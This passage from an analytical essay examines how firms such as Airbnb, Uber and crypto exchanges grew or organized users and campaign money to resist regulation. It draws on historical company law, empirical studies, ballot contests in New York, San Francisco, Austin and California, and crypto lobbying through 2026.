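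*Putting the Corporation in its Place* (Guinnane, Harris and colleagues, 2007) compared the legal forms open to businesses in Britain, the United States, France and Germany. The ordinary corporation had drawbacks for small and medium-sized firms. The private limited liability company combined legal personality and joint stock with more flexible internal rules, and most of these firms chose it over the corporation where it was available. Germany introduced it in 1892. British businesspeople and their lawyers adapted the public company to the same purpose for decades before Parliament recognized the private company in 1907. In countries that introduced the form late, firms kept using partnerships for longer.

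### Whether practice forced the law's hand

Maitland thought that lawyers had used the deed of settlement to give investors limited liability in effect, "until at length the legislature had to give way". He suggested that if Parliament had refused, companies would have printed a few lines on their letterhead telling customers that they could claim only against the company's fund, and carried on business.

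Some evidence supports this. Companies multiplied while the Bubble Act was in force, and officials rarely prosecuted them. Harris concludes that the act had limited legal and economic effects, and Paul (2023), in *Introduction*, calls his case persuasive for the English economy. Lawmakers also modelled the company of 1862 on the deed-of-settlement company, which was already in use. After so many years, an enforced ban would have hurt many investors.

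But the growth of companies doesn't show that deeds were an adequate substitute for incorporation. Much of that growth came from canals and railways, which Parliament had authorized. Unincorporated companies also increasingly planned to apply for incorporation, which suggests that their deeds didn't give them everything they wanted. The 1844 act was as much a means of supervising companies as a concession to them.

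Pressure from business explains the timing of limited liability even less well. Chaplin says historians have found little enthusiasm for it among the investors and businessmen who might have gained from it, and some successful ones opposed it. One historian calculated that as late as 1885 only 10% of important English firms were limited companies. Chaplin gives more weight to the crises of the late 1840s, the American example, the large number of lawyers elected to Parliament in 1852, and the campaign by Field, Lamont and Lowe. Joint-stock companies had already become familiar and hard to abolish through use, but limited liability for their shareholders required political action.

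The notice on Maitland's letter-paper would also have worked only on people who read it. A company can ask its suppliers to give up their claims against its shareholders, but it can't make that agreement in advance with a stranger its train injures. Only a court or a legislature could take away that stranger's claim.

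## Growing until a ban becomes costly

English joint-stock companies took several generations to become so common that abolishing them would have hurt many investors. Some recent start-ups have tried to reach that position in a few years. Journalists called this growing "too big to ban", and Barry and Pollman adopted the phrase to describe rapid growth as a political tactic.

Such growth can be expensive. Uber once cut its fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by a quarter and paid drivers the difference. DraftKings and FanDuel, which run online fantasy-sports contests for money, spent millions on advertising and returned much of their revenue to players as prizes. When New York's attorney general decided the two companies were breaking the law, DraftKings promised to fight for its customers in the state, who numbered more than half a million.

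Airbnb tried the same thing with housing. The company started in San Francisco in 2008 and runs a website where people rent out spare rooms or whole homes to travellers, in many cities against local law. By December 2015 investors valued it at $25.5 billion. Yishan Wong, the investor who thought breaking minor laws was tactically wise, predicted that by the time officials had noticed Airbnb, argued about it, passed new rules and enforced them, it would be a viable business worldwide with most of the public on its side. New York's officials did take a long time to act, but the outcome there was not the one he predicted.

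### Thousands of small hosts

Since 2011, New York State has banned stays of less than 30 days in apartment buildings unless the permanent resident is there too. Airbnb fought the law and then left its listings policy unchanged. In 2013 the travel-news site Skift pointed out that thousands of Airbnb's listings in New York City were illegal.

The city could fine hosts, but it had no list of them because they did not have to register. Landlords also sometimes had to pay the fines when their tenants illegally rented out their apartments, according to The Real Deal's *“Airbnbust” rocks New York’s short-term rental landscape*.

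A hotel is much easier to police than hundreds of separate hosts. If a 500-room hotel breaks the rules, the city can fine one company or close one building. To act against 500 hosts, it has to find each address, prove that a paying guest stayed there while the resident was away, and bring 500 cases. If each case takes an inspector two working days, a city with 13,000 illegal listings would need almost 120 inspectors working for a year, and some hosts would start again as soon as the inspectors left.

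Meanwhile, in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, Airbnb listings in the median zip code grew by 28% a year in the early to mid-2010s, enough to double in less than three years. Counts for New York vary widely with the method and the date. *The impact of new short-term rental regulations on New York City*, by UPGO, a research group at McGill University, forecast 56,800 listings on an average day if the city did not tighten its rules.

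In some places, growth seemed to work as Wong expected. San Francisco changed its housing law in Airbnb's favour in October 2014. The city's legislators later voted to limit short lets to 60 days a year, but the mayor vetoed it.

### What size changes

A ban on a popular service seems to have greater downsides than a ban on an obscure one, but the popular service may also do more harm. A simple model with invented figures shows why size alone doesn't determine whether a ban is worthwhile.

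Suppose each user gains $50 a year from a service, and each user's activity costs other people $20 a year, for example through noise or higher rents. Allowing the service then brings a net gain of $30 per user, whether it has a hundred users or a million. If the cost to other people is $60, there is a net loss of $10 per user, again at any size.

| Users | Users' yearly gain | Others' yearly loss at $20 per user | Others' yearly loss at $60 per user |
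|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| 100,000 | $5 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | $20 million | $60 million |

A firm's size begins to matter when its users have to organize. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to contact users, keep them informed and bring them to hearings, however many there are. Users together have that much at stake only once there are 100,000 of them. Officials hear from both sides above that number, but below it they hear mainly from established competitors, who already have a trade association, and they may ban a service that does more good than harm.

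The real threshold could be higher or lower. If users would give up only a tenth of their gain to defend the service, the threshold rises to a million users. But a company can lower it by paying for the organizing, as Airbnb did with its host clubs and a ballot campaign.

If the service costs everyone else $60 a year per user, its users should not be able to save it by organizing. With a million users, a ban would cost them $50 million a year and save everyone else $60 million, so growth has strengthened the case for a ban. This assumes that officials weigh both groups equally. If the people the service harms are scattered and officials give their losses half the weight, the $60 counts as $30 and the service survives. A large firm can therefore be safe because officials hear from its users more easily than from the people it harms.

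Time matters too, because people make plans around a service that officials have tolerated. If a ban would also cost each user a one-off $30, perhaps for furniture bought for guests, its gain of $10 a year per user would take three years to cover that loss. The delay depends on how much each user has invested, not on the number of users.

Local officials may also ignore gains that go to people who vote elsewhere. If visitors receive $35 of the $50, residents gain $15 and lose $20, so a city council may ban a service that benefits people overall. Barry and Pollman describe the opposite problem, in which a town relaxes its pollution rules because most of the dirty water flows to other towns.

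### How cities first reacted to ride-hailing

Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, asked why some American cities banned ride-hailing while others accepted it. Of the 208 local markets that UberX had entered by the end of 2015, they studied the 174 with a clearly defined city government. They used more than 8,000 news articles to determine how each city first reacted. They counted a reaction as a ban if officials ordered the companies to stop, or if new rules were so strict that at least one company left. Sixty-two cities, or 36%, banned the service soon after it arrived.

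The researchers expected a mayor facing strong rivals to side with the many people who liked the service. A mayor with a safe seat could protect local taxi companies with little risk of losing office, and had often known their owners for years. The researchers measured how safe a seat was by the number of terms the mayor had won.

They estimated that one more mayoral term raised the chance of a ban by about 4 percentage points in a typical city, after allowing for the size of the local taxi trade, the crime rate and other differences. They also compared cities whose mayors had won at least three terms with otherwise similar cities. The chance of a ban was 19 percentage points higher under the long-serving mayors, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 40 points.

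A mayor's safe seat had less effect on the chance of a ban in larger cities. Under a mayor who had won four terms, the estimated chance was 46% in smaller cities and 11% in larger ones. Paik and colleagues suggest that in a large city it is easier to collect thousands of signatures or find an expert to answer the taxi companies, which fits the idea of a threshold for organizing. High unemployment also weakened the effect of a safe seat, perhaps because mayors did not want to turn away work for drivers. The statistical evidence was borderline for both city size and unemployment.

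The study offers less evidence about firms that have already grown, because it records each city's first reaction, when UberX had had little time to win local users. Cities that Uber entered later were less likely to ban it, perhaps because its growth elsewhere had made it harder to refuse, but this pattern was too weak to rely on once the researchers allowed for other differences. The number of terms a mayor has served is also an imperfect measure of political competition, since a mayor may keep winning because voters are content. A ban in the data did not always remove the service. Lyft often left when a city told it to, while Uber more often stayed and fought, and some cities later reached agreements with the companies.

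### How short lets affect rents

Airbnb's effect on tenants is harder to see than Uber's effect on taxi owners, who knew why they were losing money. A landlord who switches an apartment from tenants to tourists leaves one fewer home for residents, and rents nearby rise a little. Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2021) measured this in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, using Airbnb listings collected across the United States between 2012 and 2016 and local rents and house prices from the property website Zillow.

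A neighbourhood that becomes fashionable attracts both tourists and tenants, so Airbnb listings and rents may rise together without one causing the other. To isolate Airbnb's effect, the researchers combined the worldwide growth in Google searches for Airbnb with the number of restaurants, bars, hotels and similar businesses in each zip code in 2010. As Airbnb became better known, landlords in areas that already attracted tourists had more reason to switch to short lets than landlords elsewhere. If rents in those areas also rose faster as searches grew, Airbnb was the likely cause.

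They found that a 1% increase in listings raised rents by 0.018% and house prices by 0.026% in a zip code where owners lived in 72% of the homes, the median share. At the usual growth in listings, this added about $9 to the typical monthly rent each year, roughly a fifth of the actual increase. It added $1,800 to the typical house price, about a seventh of the increase.

The effect on rents was larger where fewer homes were owner-occupied. It was 0.024% where 56% were and 0.014% where 82% were. The total number of homes did not change, but the number available to long-term tenants fell. These results suggest that many landlords were moving whole homes out of the ordinary rental market. Barry and Pollman's argument that Airbnb in effect expands the supply of property by putting unused space to work is true of a spare room, but not of a home that would otherwise have been let to a long-term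 tenant.

As a check, Barron and colleagues shuffled the listing numbers among zip codes 1,000 times, and the effect disappeared in more than 99% of the trials. But they could not see how often people booked each listing, or rule out every other trend that might have affected the same neighbourhoods.

These findings help explain why a city might tolerate Airbnb even if it harmed more people than it helped. A tenant who pays $9 a month more is unlikely to trace the increase to short lets, while a host knows what a ban would cost. Local homeowners and landlords also gain when prices and rents rise. But many of the guests who benefit live elsewhere and cannot vote for the officials who set the rules. In an article on their results, Barron, Kung and Proserpio proposed limiting how many homes can move into the short-let market while still allowing people to share the homes they live in.

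### New York makes the platforms responsible

New York City found a way to enforce its rules without chasing thousands of hosts. The city council adopted Local Law 18 in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in September 2023, after a court dismissed Airbnb's suit to stop it. The Broadsheet's *Prevalence of Short-Term Rentals in Lower Manhattan Drops as New Law Takes Effect* describes the main rules. Hosts must register with the city's Office of Special Enforcement. Landlords and the boards of co-operative and condominium buildings can add their buildings to a list of those where the city will not allow short lets. Airbnb and similar websites may not process bookings for unregistered hosts. They must also give the city information about hosts, and face large fines if they do not comply.

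Most of the rentals that disappeared had already been illegal. The city could now act against a few companies with offices, bank accounts and lawyers, and those companies had to remove the listings. Airbnb's size helped the city, which could deal with thousands of hosts at once by regulating one website.

Airbnb had 83% fewer short-term listings in New York City in July 2024 than a year earlier, according to Skift's *Takeaways From NYC's Near-Ban on Airbnb* (2024). The datastream newsletter's *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* reported an 88% fall, from almost 13,000 before enforcement to about 1,600 in 2026. Some of the missing listings may still be on the site, since hosts can avoid the law by accepting only stays of 30 days or more. The City of New York reports that more than 3,500 hosts have registered, and its enforcement office says illegal letting has shrunk to a level its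 inspectors can handle.

The effect on rents is much less certain. UPGO had forecast that strong enforcement could return 8,700 homes to the market. But more than 20 months after enforcement began, Airbnb claimed in *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* that Manhattan's median rent had risen by 4.1% and vacancy rates had not changed. By 2026 rents in the city were up 11%, according to datastream. A Hospitality Net article that gives Airbnb's side adds that the company's listings had made up less than 1% of the city's housing.

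These figures do not show what rents would have been without the law, but the national study allows a rough estimate. It implies that a fall in listings from 13,000 to 1,600 would leave rents nearly 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, so an 11% rise would have been about 15% without the law. Rising rents are therefore not enough to prove that the law failed. The calculation cannot show that the law worked either, because it applies a national estimate to a far larger change than the usual growth in listings, in a city where most households rent.

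Hotels gained more visibly. In the first half of 2024, their revenue per available room rose by 10.1% in New York, compared with 2.5% in the other 24 largest American hotel markets. Visitors, most of whom do not vote in New York, paid much of the increase. Some residents lost too. The article on Hospitality Net projects that the boroughs outside Manhattan could lose $1.6 billion in visitor spending and more than 15,700 jobs, although this estimate comes from the side that lost the dispute.

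Airbnb's opponents were also better organized than the scattered losers in the model. Landlord groups, including the Real Estate Board of New York, welcomed the law, and hotels stood to gain from it. In 2026 leading council members refused a one-month exemption, arguing that it would harm renters when they were most vulnerable. Three years of enforcement had not made the public angry enough to change the members' minds.

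### Barcelona plans to let its licences expire

In June 2024 Barcelona's mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would end its licensed tourist flats by not renewing any of the 10,101 licences when they expire in November 2028. A Catalan decree of 2023 made this possible by limiting these licences to five years in places with housing shortages, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the decree in March 2025. The long notice reduces the cost of a ban, because owners have time to earn back what they spent and find another use for the flats.

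The benefit to tenants may be modest. Collboni said that rents in the city had risen by 68% in ten years, but a 2019 working paper that Barron and colleagues cite attributed an increase of only 1.9% to Airbnb. Under the plan, even owners with full legal permission may lose it when their licences run out. They still have a chance to defeat the plan, because Barcelona is due to elect a new city council in May 2027, eighteen months before the licences expire.

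## Organizing users as a political constituency

Satisfied customers have little political influence until someone organizes them. Companies have long paid outside consultancies to do this. In *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America*, the sociologist Edward Walker (2012) estimated that these consultancies had become a $1 billion-a-year industry in the United States. A company with an app can do much of the work itself, because it can reach customers on their phones while they are using the service.

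### How a campaign works

Organizing users for political ends, or user mobilization, starts with a list of people and a way to contact them. Uber's app gave it both. In 2017 the company told riders in its terms of use that it might use their information to inform them about elections and other political processes affecting its services, according to *Are We All Amazon Primed* (Culpepper and Thelen 2019). In Portland, Oregon, where Uber could not yet carry passengers, it delivered free ice cream and then recruited the recipients to lobby local officials, according to *The Uber-ization of Activism* (Walker 2015).

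The company then warns users that officials are about to take the service away or make it worse, and gives them a ready-made message to send. When the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would have restricted Uber's business, Uber used its app to ask riders to sign a petition for the governor to veto it. Barry and Pollman report that 25,000 people signed in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill, and Uber's lobbyists then defeated an attempt to override the veto.

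Such messages can turn a decision that few people would have noticed into a public dispute. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers there the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds emailed him, and he spent the weekend replying. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists to press its case, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. The lobbyists then proposed a temporary permit, which the state granted several weeks later.

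Officials cannot easily tell what such messages mean. Signing takes a few seconds, so many of the 25,000 people who signed in Illinois may have cared very little about the bill. But without the app, most of them would probably have said nothing.

### Why politicians might give way

Political scientists usually trace the power of business to two sources. A company can lobby officials and donate to their campaigns, and politicians may fear that it will invest elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen add a third, which they call platform power. Large platforms have it when people use them so often that politicians are afraid to interfere.

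Culpepper and Thelen argue that users of a successful platform take the company's side against regulation because they both like it and depend on it. Households also depend on their electricity company, but they want the state to stop it from overcharging them. Lego's customers love the company but could easily manage without it. A politician may anticipate platform users' anger and leave the company alone even if none of them has written to complain.

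Culpepper and Thelen offer some evidence of goodwill towards the technology industry. In a 2018 international survey, 74% of people trusted technology companies to do what is right, more than any other industry. In an American survey, 56% thought technology companies should restrict false information online, even at some cost to freedom of information, while 39% thought the government should. These figures don't show that anyone would vote against a politician to protect an app. Culpepper and Thelen describe their article as mainly conceptual, and they chose its cases to illustrate the idea.

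They also expect this support to fail sometimes. A scandal or a new rule may set users' interests against the company's, as when Facebook users learned what had happened to their personal data. Or people may start to judge the company as citizens instead of as customers, as happened in Denmark before Uber closed its service there. Taxi companies suggested that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded tax. The country's largest union then hired a public relations firm, which had a comic actor play an Uber enthusiast called "Poul Uberman" in a series of films. His colleagues and mother-in-law kept showing him what the service did to the welfare state. The films had over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

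### Sponsored support

Critics object that companies manufacture much of this support. Stemler (2018) argues in *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy* that platforms ask users for help directly and also exploit their irrational behaviour, which she finds more troubling. Walker thinks a grassroots campaign should start with the people taking part, whereas in Uber's case a $50 billion corporation chose the cause and wrote the message.

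India's telecommunications regulator made a similar complaint in 2015. Facebook wanted to offer Indians free access to a limited set of internet services and urged its users to support the plan in a public consultation. The regulator objected that Facebook's "templated response" did not answer its questions and that the company was speaking for its users without their consent. Facebook spent $45 million on publicity, but the regulator banned such schemes in February 2016. The regulators were not elected, so they had less reason than a mayor to fear the users.

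The most detailed evidence is on Airbnb's host clubs. For *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation*, Yates (2021) interviewed 21 former Airbnb public policy staff, who had worked in 14 countries. Organizers typically telephoned every host in a city, looking for people with one property and a sympathetic story, such as a lost job or an illness. They invited a promising host to lunch, met again near the host's home to talk about money and family troubles, and gradually asked for more, from signing a petition to speaking at a public hearing. Staff edited and rehearsed the hosts' stories with them.

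Organizers mostly avoided recruiting hosts with several properties. One organizer, asked whether she recruited such hosts, replied, "My mission was actually to keep them away". But professional operators accounted for 59% of Airbnb's listings, according to research that Yates cites, while single rooms in a host's home made up only 8%. Officials who met the clubs would have been misled about who was letting property through Airbnb. Airbnb called the clubs independent, although its staff sometimes suggested policies for them to support.

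These are the recollections of a few former employees, but Airbnb also gave political campaigning as the clubs' purpose in its job advertisements and its executives' speeches. Some staff defended the work as better than ordinary lobbying, or pointed out that it had brought people to public hearings who would otherwise have stayed away. The hosts also had real interests of their own and sometimes disagreed with the company. One organizer invited far too many people to her first event. About 200 hosts came, and much of their anger was directed at Airbnb.

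Kang argues that the public can say no to a company. This claim is easier to judge from elections than from petitions, because people who didn't sign a petition can still vote.

### Four contests

In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio's Uber" feature to its app, which showed long waits or no cars and sent riders to a petition (Los Angeles Times, *Uber mobilizes customers to channel its message*, 2015). The feature greatly exaggerated the cap's immediate effect, since the cap would have limited new cars without removing existing ones. Uber also offered free rides to a rally at City Hall and paid for television advertisements, automated calls and celebrity endorsements. Walker counts 17,000 emails to the mayor and council, while Barry and Pollman count over 20,000 in five days. De Blasio postponed the decision until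 the city had studied traffic.

Uber's 2015 victory in New York lasted three years. In August 2018 the city council stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year and authorized minimum pay for drivers. The number of for-hire cars in the city had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000. Several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. Uber again warned riders about longer waits and higher fares, but each new car competed with the drivers already on the road, and a union of taxi and app drivers campaigned for the cap on licences.

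San Francisco's Proposition F, on the ballot in November 2015, would have limited short lets to 75 nights a year and made it easier for neighbours to sue. Airbnb spent $8.4 million opposing it, many times what the measure's supporters had. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Voters rejected the measure by 55% to 45%, and Airbnb announced that it would set up clubs in 100 cities. The news site Splinter reported that the company also claimed at least 60% of its users in six major cities would take action against laws restricting it.

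Airbnb still had to accept stricter enforcement. In 2016 San Francisco decided to penalize booking websites that handled rentals by unregistered hosts. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017 and agreed to help the city register hosts. About half of Airbnb's listings in the city disappeared when the registration deadline came in early 2018.

Austin's city council voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft collected enough signatures to force a public vote in May 2016 on Proposition 1, which would have replaced the city's rules with ones the companies preferred. They spent more than $8 million, sent voters many texts and leaflets, and threatened to leave if they lost. Voters rejected the proposition, and both companies left the city. They returned in 2017 after the state legislature overrode the city's rules.

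A 2019 California law made it likely that Uber, Lyft and delivery companies such as DoorDash would have to treat their drivers as employees. The companies responded with Proposition 22, which would keep drivers as independent contractors but give them some benefits, including minimum earnings for the time they spent on a job. Uber again used its app to seek users' support, according to Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists*. The companies spent over $200 million, and their opponents, mostly unions, spent about $20 million. The measure passed in November 2020 with 59% of the vote.

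A trial judge ruled Proposition 22 unconstitutional in 2021, but an appeals court largely reversed that decision. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure on the one question before it, which was whether voters could take a group of workers out of the state's compensation system for injured workers. Opponents argued that they could not, because the state constitution gives the legislature power over that compensation. The court held that voters could legislate on the subject too.

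### Explaining the results

Spending alone does not explain who won. The companies' spending per vote was highest in Austin, the only one of the three public votes that they lost:

| Vote | Companies' spending | Votes cast | Spending per vote cast | Share for the companies' side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2015 | $8.4 million | about 200,000 | about $42 | 55% |
| Austin, 2016 | over $8 million | about 87,000 | over $90 | 44% |
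| California, 2020 | over $200 million | about 17 million | about $12 | 59% |

Money may still have helped. A company may spend more where it expects to lose, and a campaign in a small city spreads its fixed costs over fewer voters. The Austin companies might have done even worse with less money, although the flood of messages may have annoyed people.

What users stood to lose seems to matter more. In New York in 2015, riders and Uber both wanted more cars, and Uber could show riders a map with no cars on it. In Austin the dispute was about fingerprinting drivers, which riders might have wanted for their own safety. Uber and Lyft also threatened to withdraw their service even though the city had not banned it, which gave residents a reason to blame the companies for the loss. Most people in Austin managed without Uber and Lyft, so they depended less on these particular companies than Culpepper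 and Thelen's theory would suggest.

The people who earn money through a platform can be its best campaigners. San Francisco's hosts could tell neighbours that they needed the income. By 2018, New York's drivers were competing with the new drivers Uber wanted to bring in, so their interests no longer matched the company's. California's drivers were divided over Proposition 22, but the companies still won comfortably.

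The amount of money opponents had also does not separate the wins from the losses. Opponents in Austin had very little and won, while California's unions had $20 million and lost. Opponents may do better with a wide alliance. In New York City, hotel unions, tenants, housing campaigners and hotel owners joined to run a $3 million campaign against Airbnb. Culpepper and Thelen think many mayors have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber because Uber's riders are often local voters.

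It is easy to find an explanation that fits four contests when there are at least four to choose from, and the places and the rules in dispute also differed. Even within New York, the number of cars, the drivers' position and Uber's reputation all changed between 2015 and 2018, so nobody can say which of them made the council act. These contests are famous because the companies chose to fight in public. Bills that officials dropped after a few phone calls, and petitions that hardly anyone signed, attracted much less attention.

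In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2025) tracked ride-hailing laws in all 50 American states from 2012 to 2019 and recorded the years in which companies asked users to sign petitions to state governments. They also counted how many of four rules each state had adopted after legalizing the service: fingerprinting, commercial licences for drivers, yearly vehicle inspections, and more insurance than the companies had agreed to with insurers. The taxi industry wanted all four rules, and the ride-hailing companies opposed them.

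A state where the companies had mobilized users was more than four times as likely to legalize ride-hailing as a similar state where they had not. But its rules were over 75% stricter, so a state that would otherwise have adopted one of the four rules might adopt nearly two. Lobbying was less strongly associated with legalization. A one-standard-deviation increase in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists was associated with a nearly 50% higher chance of legalization and rules that were 20% less strict.

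Wen and colleagues suggest that users helped the companies when both wanted the same thing. Riders wanted the service to be legal, but they also wanted to be safe, while the companies wanted to recruit drivers quickly and cheaply. In 2014, Uber asked riders to sign a petition letter against an Illinois bill. Uber claimed that an insurance requirement would raise costs for consumers and protect the taxi monopoly, but the insurance would also have protected the riders.

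In support of this explanation, the link between mobilization and stricter rules appeared only where users could rewrite the message to their legislators, perhaps because some asked for protections that the company did not want. News coverage of passengers' safety also seemed to strengthen the link. Mobilization was also associated with stricter rules that states passed later, when the companies no longer needed to accept strict rules in return for legalization. This suggests that the link did not arise only because companies in a weak position had made that bargain.

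The study cannot establish that mobilization caused these results, because Uber chose where to mobilize users and may have picked states where it was already in trouble. The researchers tried to correct for this by using Airbnb hosts' protests to predict where ride-hailing companies would mobilize users. This works only if those protests had no other connection with ride-hailing laws. The researchers concede that they may have had one, so they make no causal claims.

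Uber's campaigns aimed at state governments peaked in 2015 and then became much rarer. Wen and colleagues suspect that the company had learned the drawbacks of these campaigns, although it also had less to ask for once most states had legalized the service. Uber kept adding lobbyists, and in 2016 it had 370 in 44 states.

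## Lobbying and election money: the crypto exchanges

Uber won most of its legal changes from cities and states. The cryptocurrency exchanges had to fight over federal law, which Barry and Pollman considered harder and more expensive to change. The exchanges and their investors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

A crypto exchange runs a market in tokens, which are digital units that people own and transfer through a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. Customers send the exchange dollars, buy bitcoin or one of hundreds of other tokens, and often leave the tokens with the exchange. The exchange takes a fee on each trade. In the stock market, separate firms usually run the exchange, place customers' orders and hold their shares. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, does all three jobs.

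The rules for crypto exchanges depend on whether the tokens they list are securities or commodities. If a token is a security, like a share or a bond, an exchange that lists it must normally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the company that issued it must usually publish detailed accounts. If it is a commodity, like gold, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures contracts on it and can act against fraud, but no federal agency licenses the market where people buy and sell the token itself.

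### The Howey test

The securities laws of the 1930s cover "investment contracts" without defining them. The Supreme Court defined the term in 1946, in a case about the W. J. Howey Company. The company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, mostly to visitors who knew nothing about farming, and offered to tend the trees, sell the fruit and share the profits. The Court ruled that these deals were investment contracts because the buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's work.

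Many tokens began in a similar way. Suppose a start-up sells a million tokens at $1 each to pay programmers, and tells buyers the tokens will be worth more once its payment network is running. The buyers depend on the programmers much as Howey's customers depended on the farmers. But no company raised money by selling Bitcoin, and the SEC accepted that it was not a security.

Resales are harder to classify. Someone who buys the start-up's token on Coinbase pays another trader, not the start-up, and may never have read its promises. Coinbase argued that this was not an investment contract, because the start-up owed the buyer nothing. The SEC replied that the buyer was still betting on the start-up's work. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the payments company Ripple had sold securities when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold the token to the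 public through exchanges. Later that month another judge in the same court rejected the distinction between the two kinds of sale.

### Whether an exchange could have complied

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, thought most tokens were securities and told exchanges to register. Coinbase said it had no workable way to do so. A registered exchange can list only registered securities, and hardly any issuers had registered their tokens. Some tokens had no company behind them to file accounts. Only brokers can trade directly on a registered exchange, but Coinbase's customers traded directly through its app.

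The SEC answered that a business model that doesn't fit the law is not exempt from it, and that keeping the jobs separate protects customers from a company that might misuse their property. In May 2023 a small firm called Prometheum won approval as a broker for tokens that are securities, which suggested that a lawful route existed. But Prometheum was not yet offering any tokens for trading.

Coinbase asked the SEC in July 2022 to write new rules for tokens, and the SEC refused. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal, but did not order the agency to write rules. Coinbase could not have registered with the SEC and kept its existing business. It could probably have satisfied the SEC by dropping every disputed token and selling mainly bitcoin, much as Uber could have used only licensed drivers.

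### FTX's lobbying and the suit against Coinbase

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, was the industry's most prominent lobbyist in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified before Congress and gave about $40 million to campaigns and political committees for that year's elections, mostly on the Democratic side. He also backed a Senate bill that would have put the CFTC in charge of exchanges.

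In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, much of which had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. Prosecutors later alleged that he had also used customers' money to make more than $100 million in political donations. The Senate bill never came to a vote. The collapse strengthened the argument for keeping customers' property away from the people who run the exchange.

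On 6 June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. It had sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, the day before. The SEC named 13 tokens on Coinbase that it considered securities, though it needed to prove its case for only one. Coinbase objected that the SEC had let it sell shares to the public in 2021, when its business was already publicly known. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this argument and let most of the case go ahead in March 2024.

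### Fairshake and Stand With Crypto

Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz provided most of the money for Fairshake, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Fairshake's two affiliates were Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, the technology writer Molly White (2026) puts the crypto industry's spending on the 2024 elections at $130 million.

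Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. Early in 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and accused her of taking money from other industries. She lost the primary. Uber had wanted its riders to know that their service was at stake, whereas Fairshake's message seems to have been meant for politicians, who could see what might happen to them if they opposed the industry.

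The biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) says the industry spent $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, while The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026) reports $12 million from Fairshake. Brown lost, 46.4% to 50.2%. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, concluded that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

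Coinbase also launched an advocacy group, Stand With Crypto, in August 2023 to organize token owners. The group grades politicians from A to F and asks its members to contact them and vote. Most of the candidates it endorsed in 2024 were already likely to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that 32 of the 39 were incumbents, and that forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning.

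### A dismissal, a law and a bill

Donald Trump had once called bitcoin a scam, but in July 2024 he promised a bitcoin conference that he would sack Gensler. Gensler left the SEC when Trump took office in January 2025. On 27 February the SEC dropped the Coinbase suit, and Coinbase paid no fine. The agency said it wanted to reform its crypto policy and was not judging the merits of the case. As a result, no appeals court decided whether Coinbase's tokens were securities.

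Congress then passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive federal framework for stablecoins. Trump signed the act on 18 July 2025, and it is due to take effect on 18 January 2027.

The exchanges had more to gain from the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, which the House passed by 294 votes to 134 in the same month. The House bill would have settled the resale question in Coinbase's favour. The SEC would still have regulated a start-up's sale of tokens to raise money, but people could then have traded those tokens as "digital commodities" on exchanges that the CFTC supervised.

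| | GENIUS Act (law) | CLARITY Act as the House passed it (not law) |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Approved companies may issue dollar stablecoins, which do not count as securities | Exchanges may list tokens that qualify as digital commodities |
| Registration | Issuers need approval from a federal regulator, or from a qualifying state regulator if they have issued no more than $10 billion | Exchanges, brokers and dealers register with the CFTC; start-ups raising money file disclosures with the SEC |
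| Reserves and customers' property | At least $1 in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each $1 token, with a monthly report that an accounting firm examines | Exchanges keep customers' property separate from their own and use a qualified custodian |
| Customer identification | Issuers identify customers, report suspicious transactions and freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to | Exchanges, brokers and dealers have similar duties to identify customers and report suspicious transactions |

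Older money-transmission rules already required exchanges to identify their customers. The duty to keep customers' property separate would have changed more, since FTX had failed because it did not do this.

### Why the Senate stopped the bill

On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to begin debate on the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed. No Democrat voted to advance it, and four Republicans voted no, including Thom Tillis, who did so to be able to ask for another vote.

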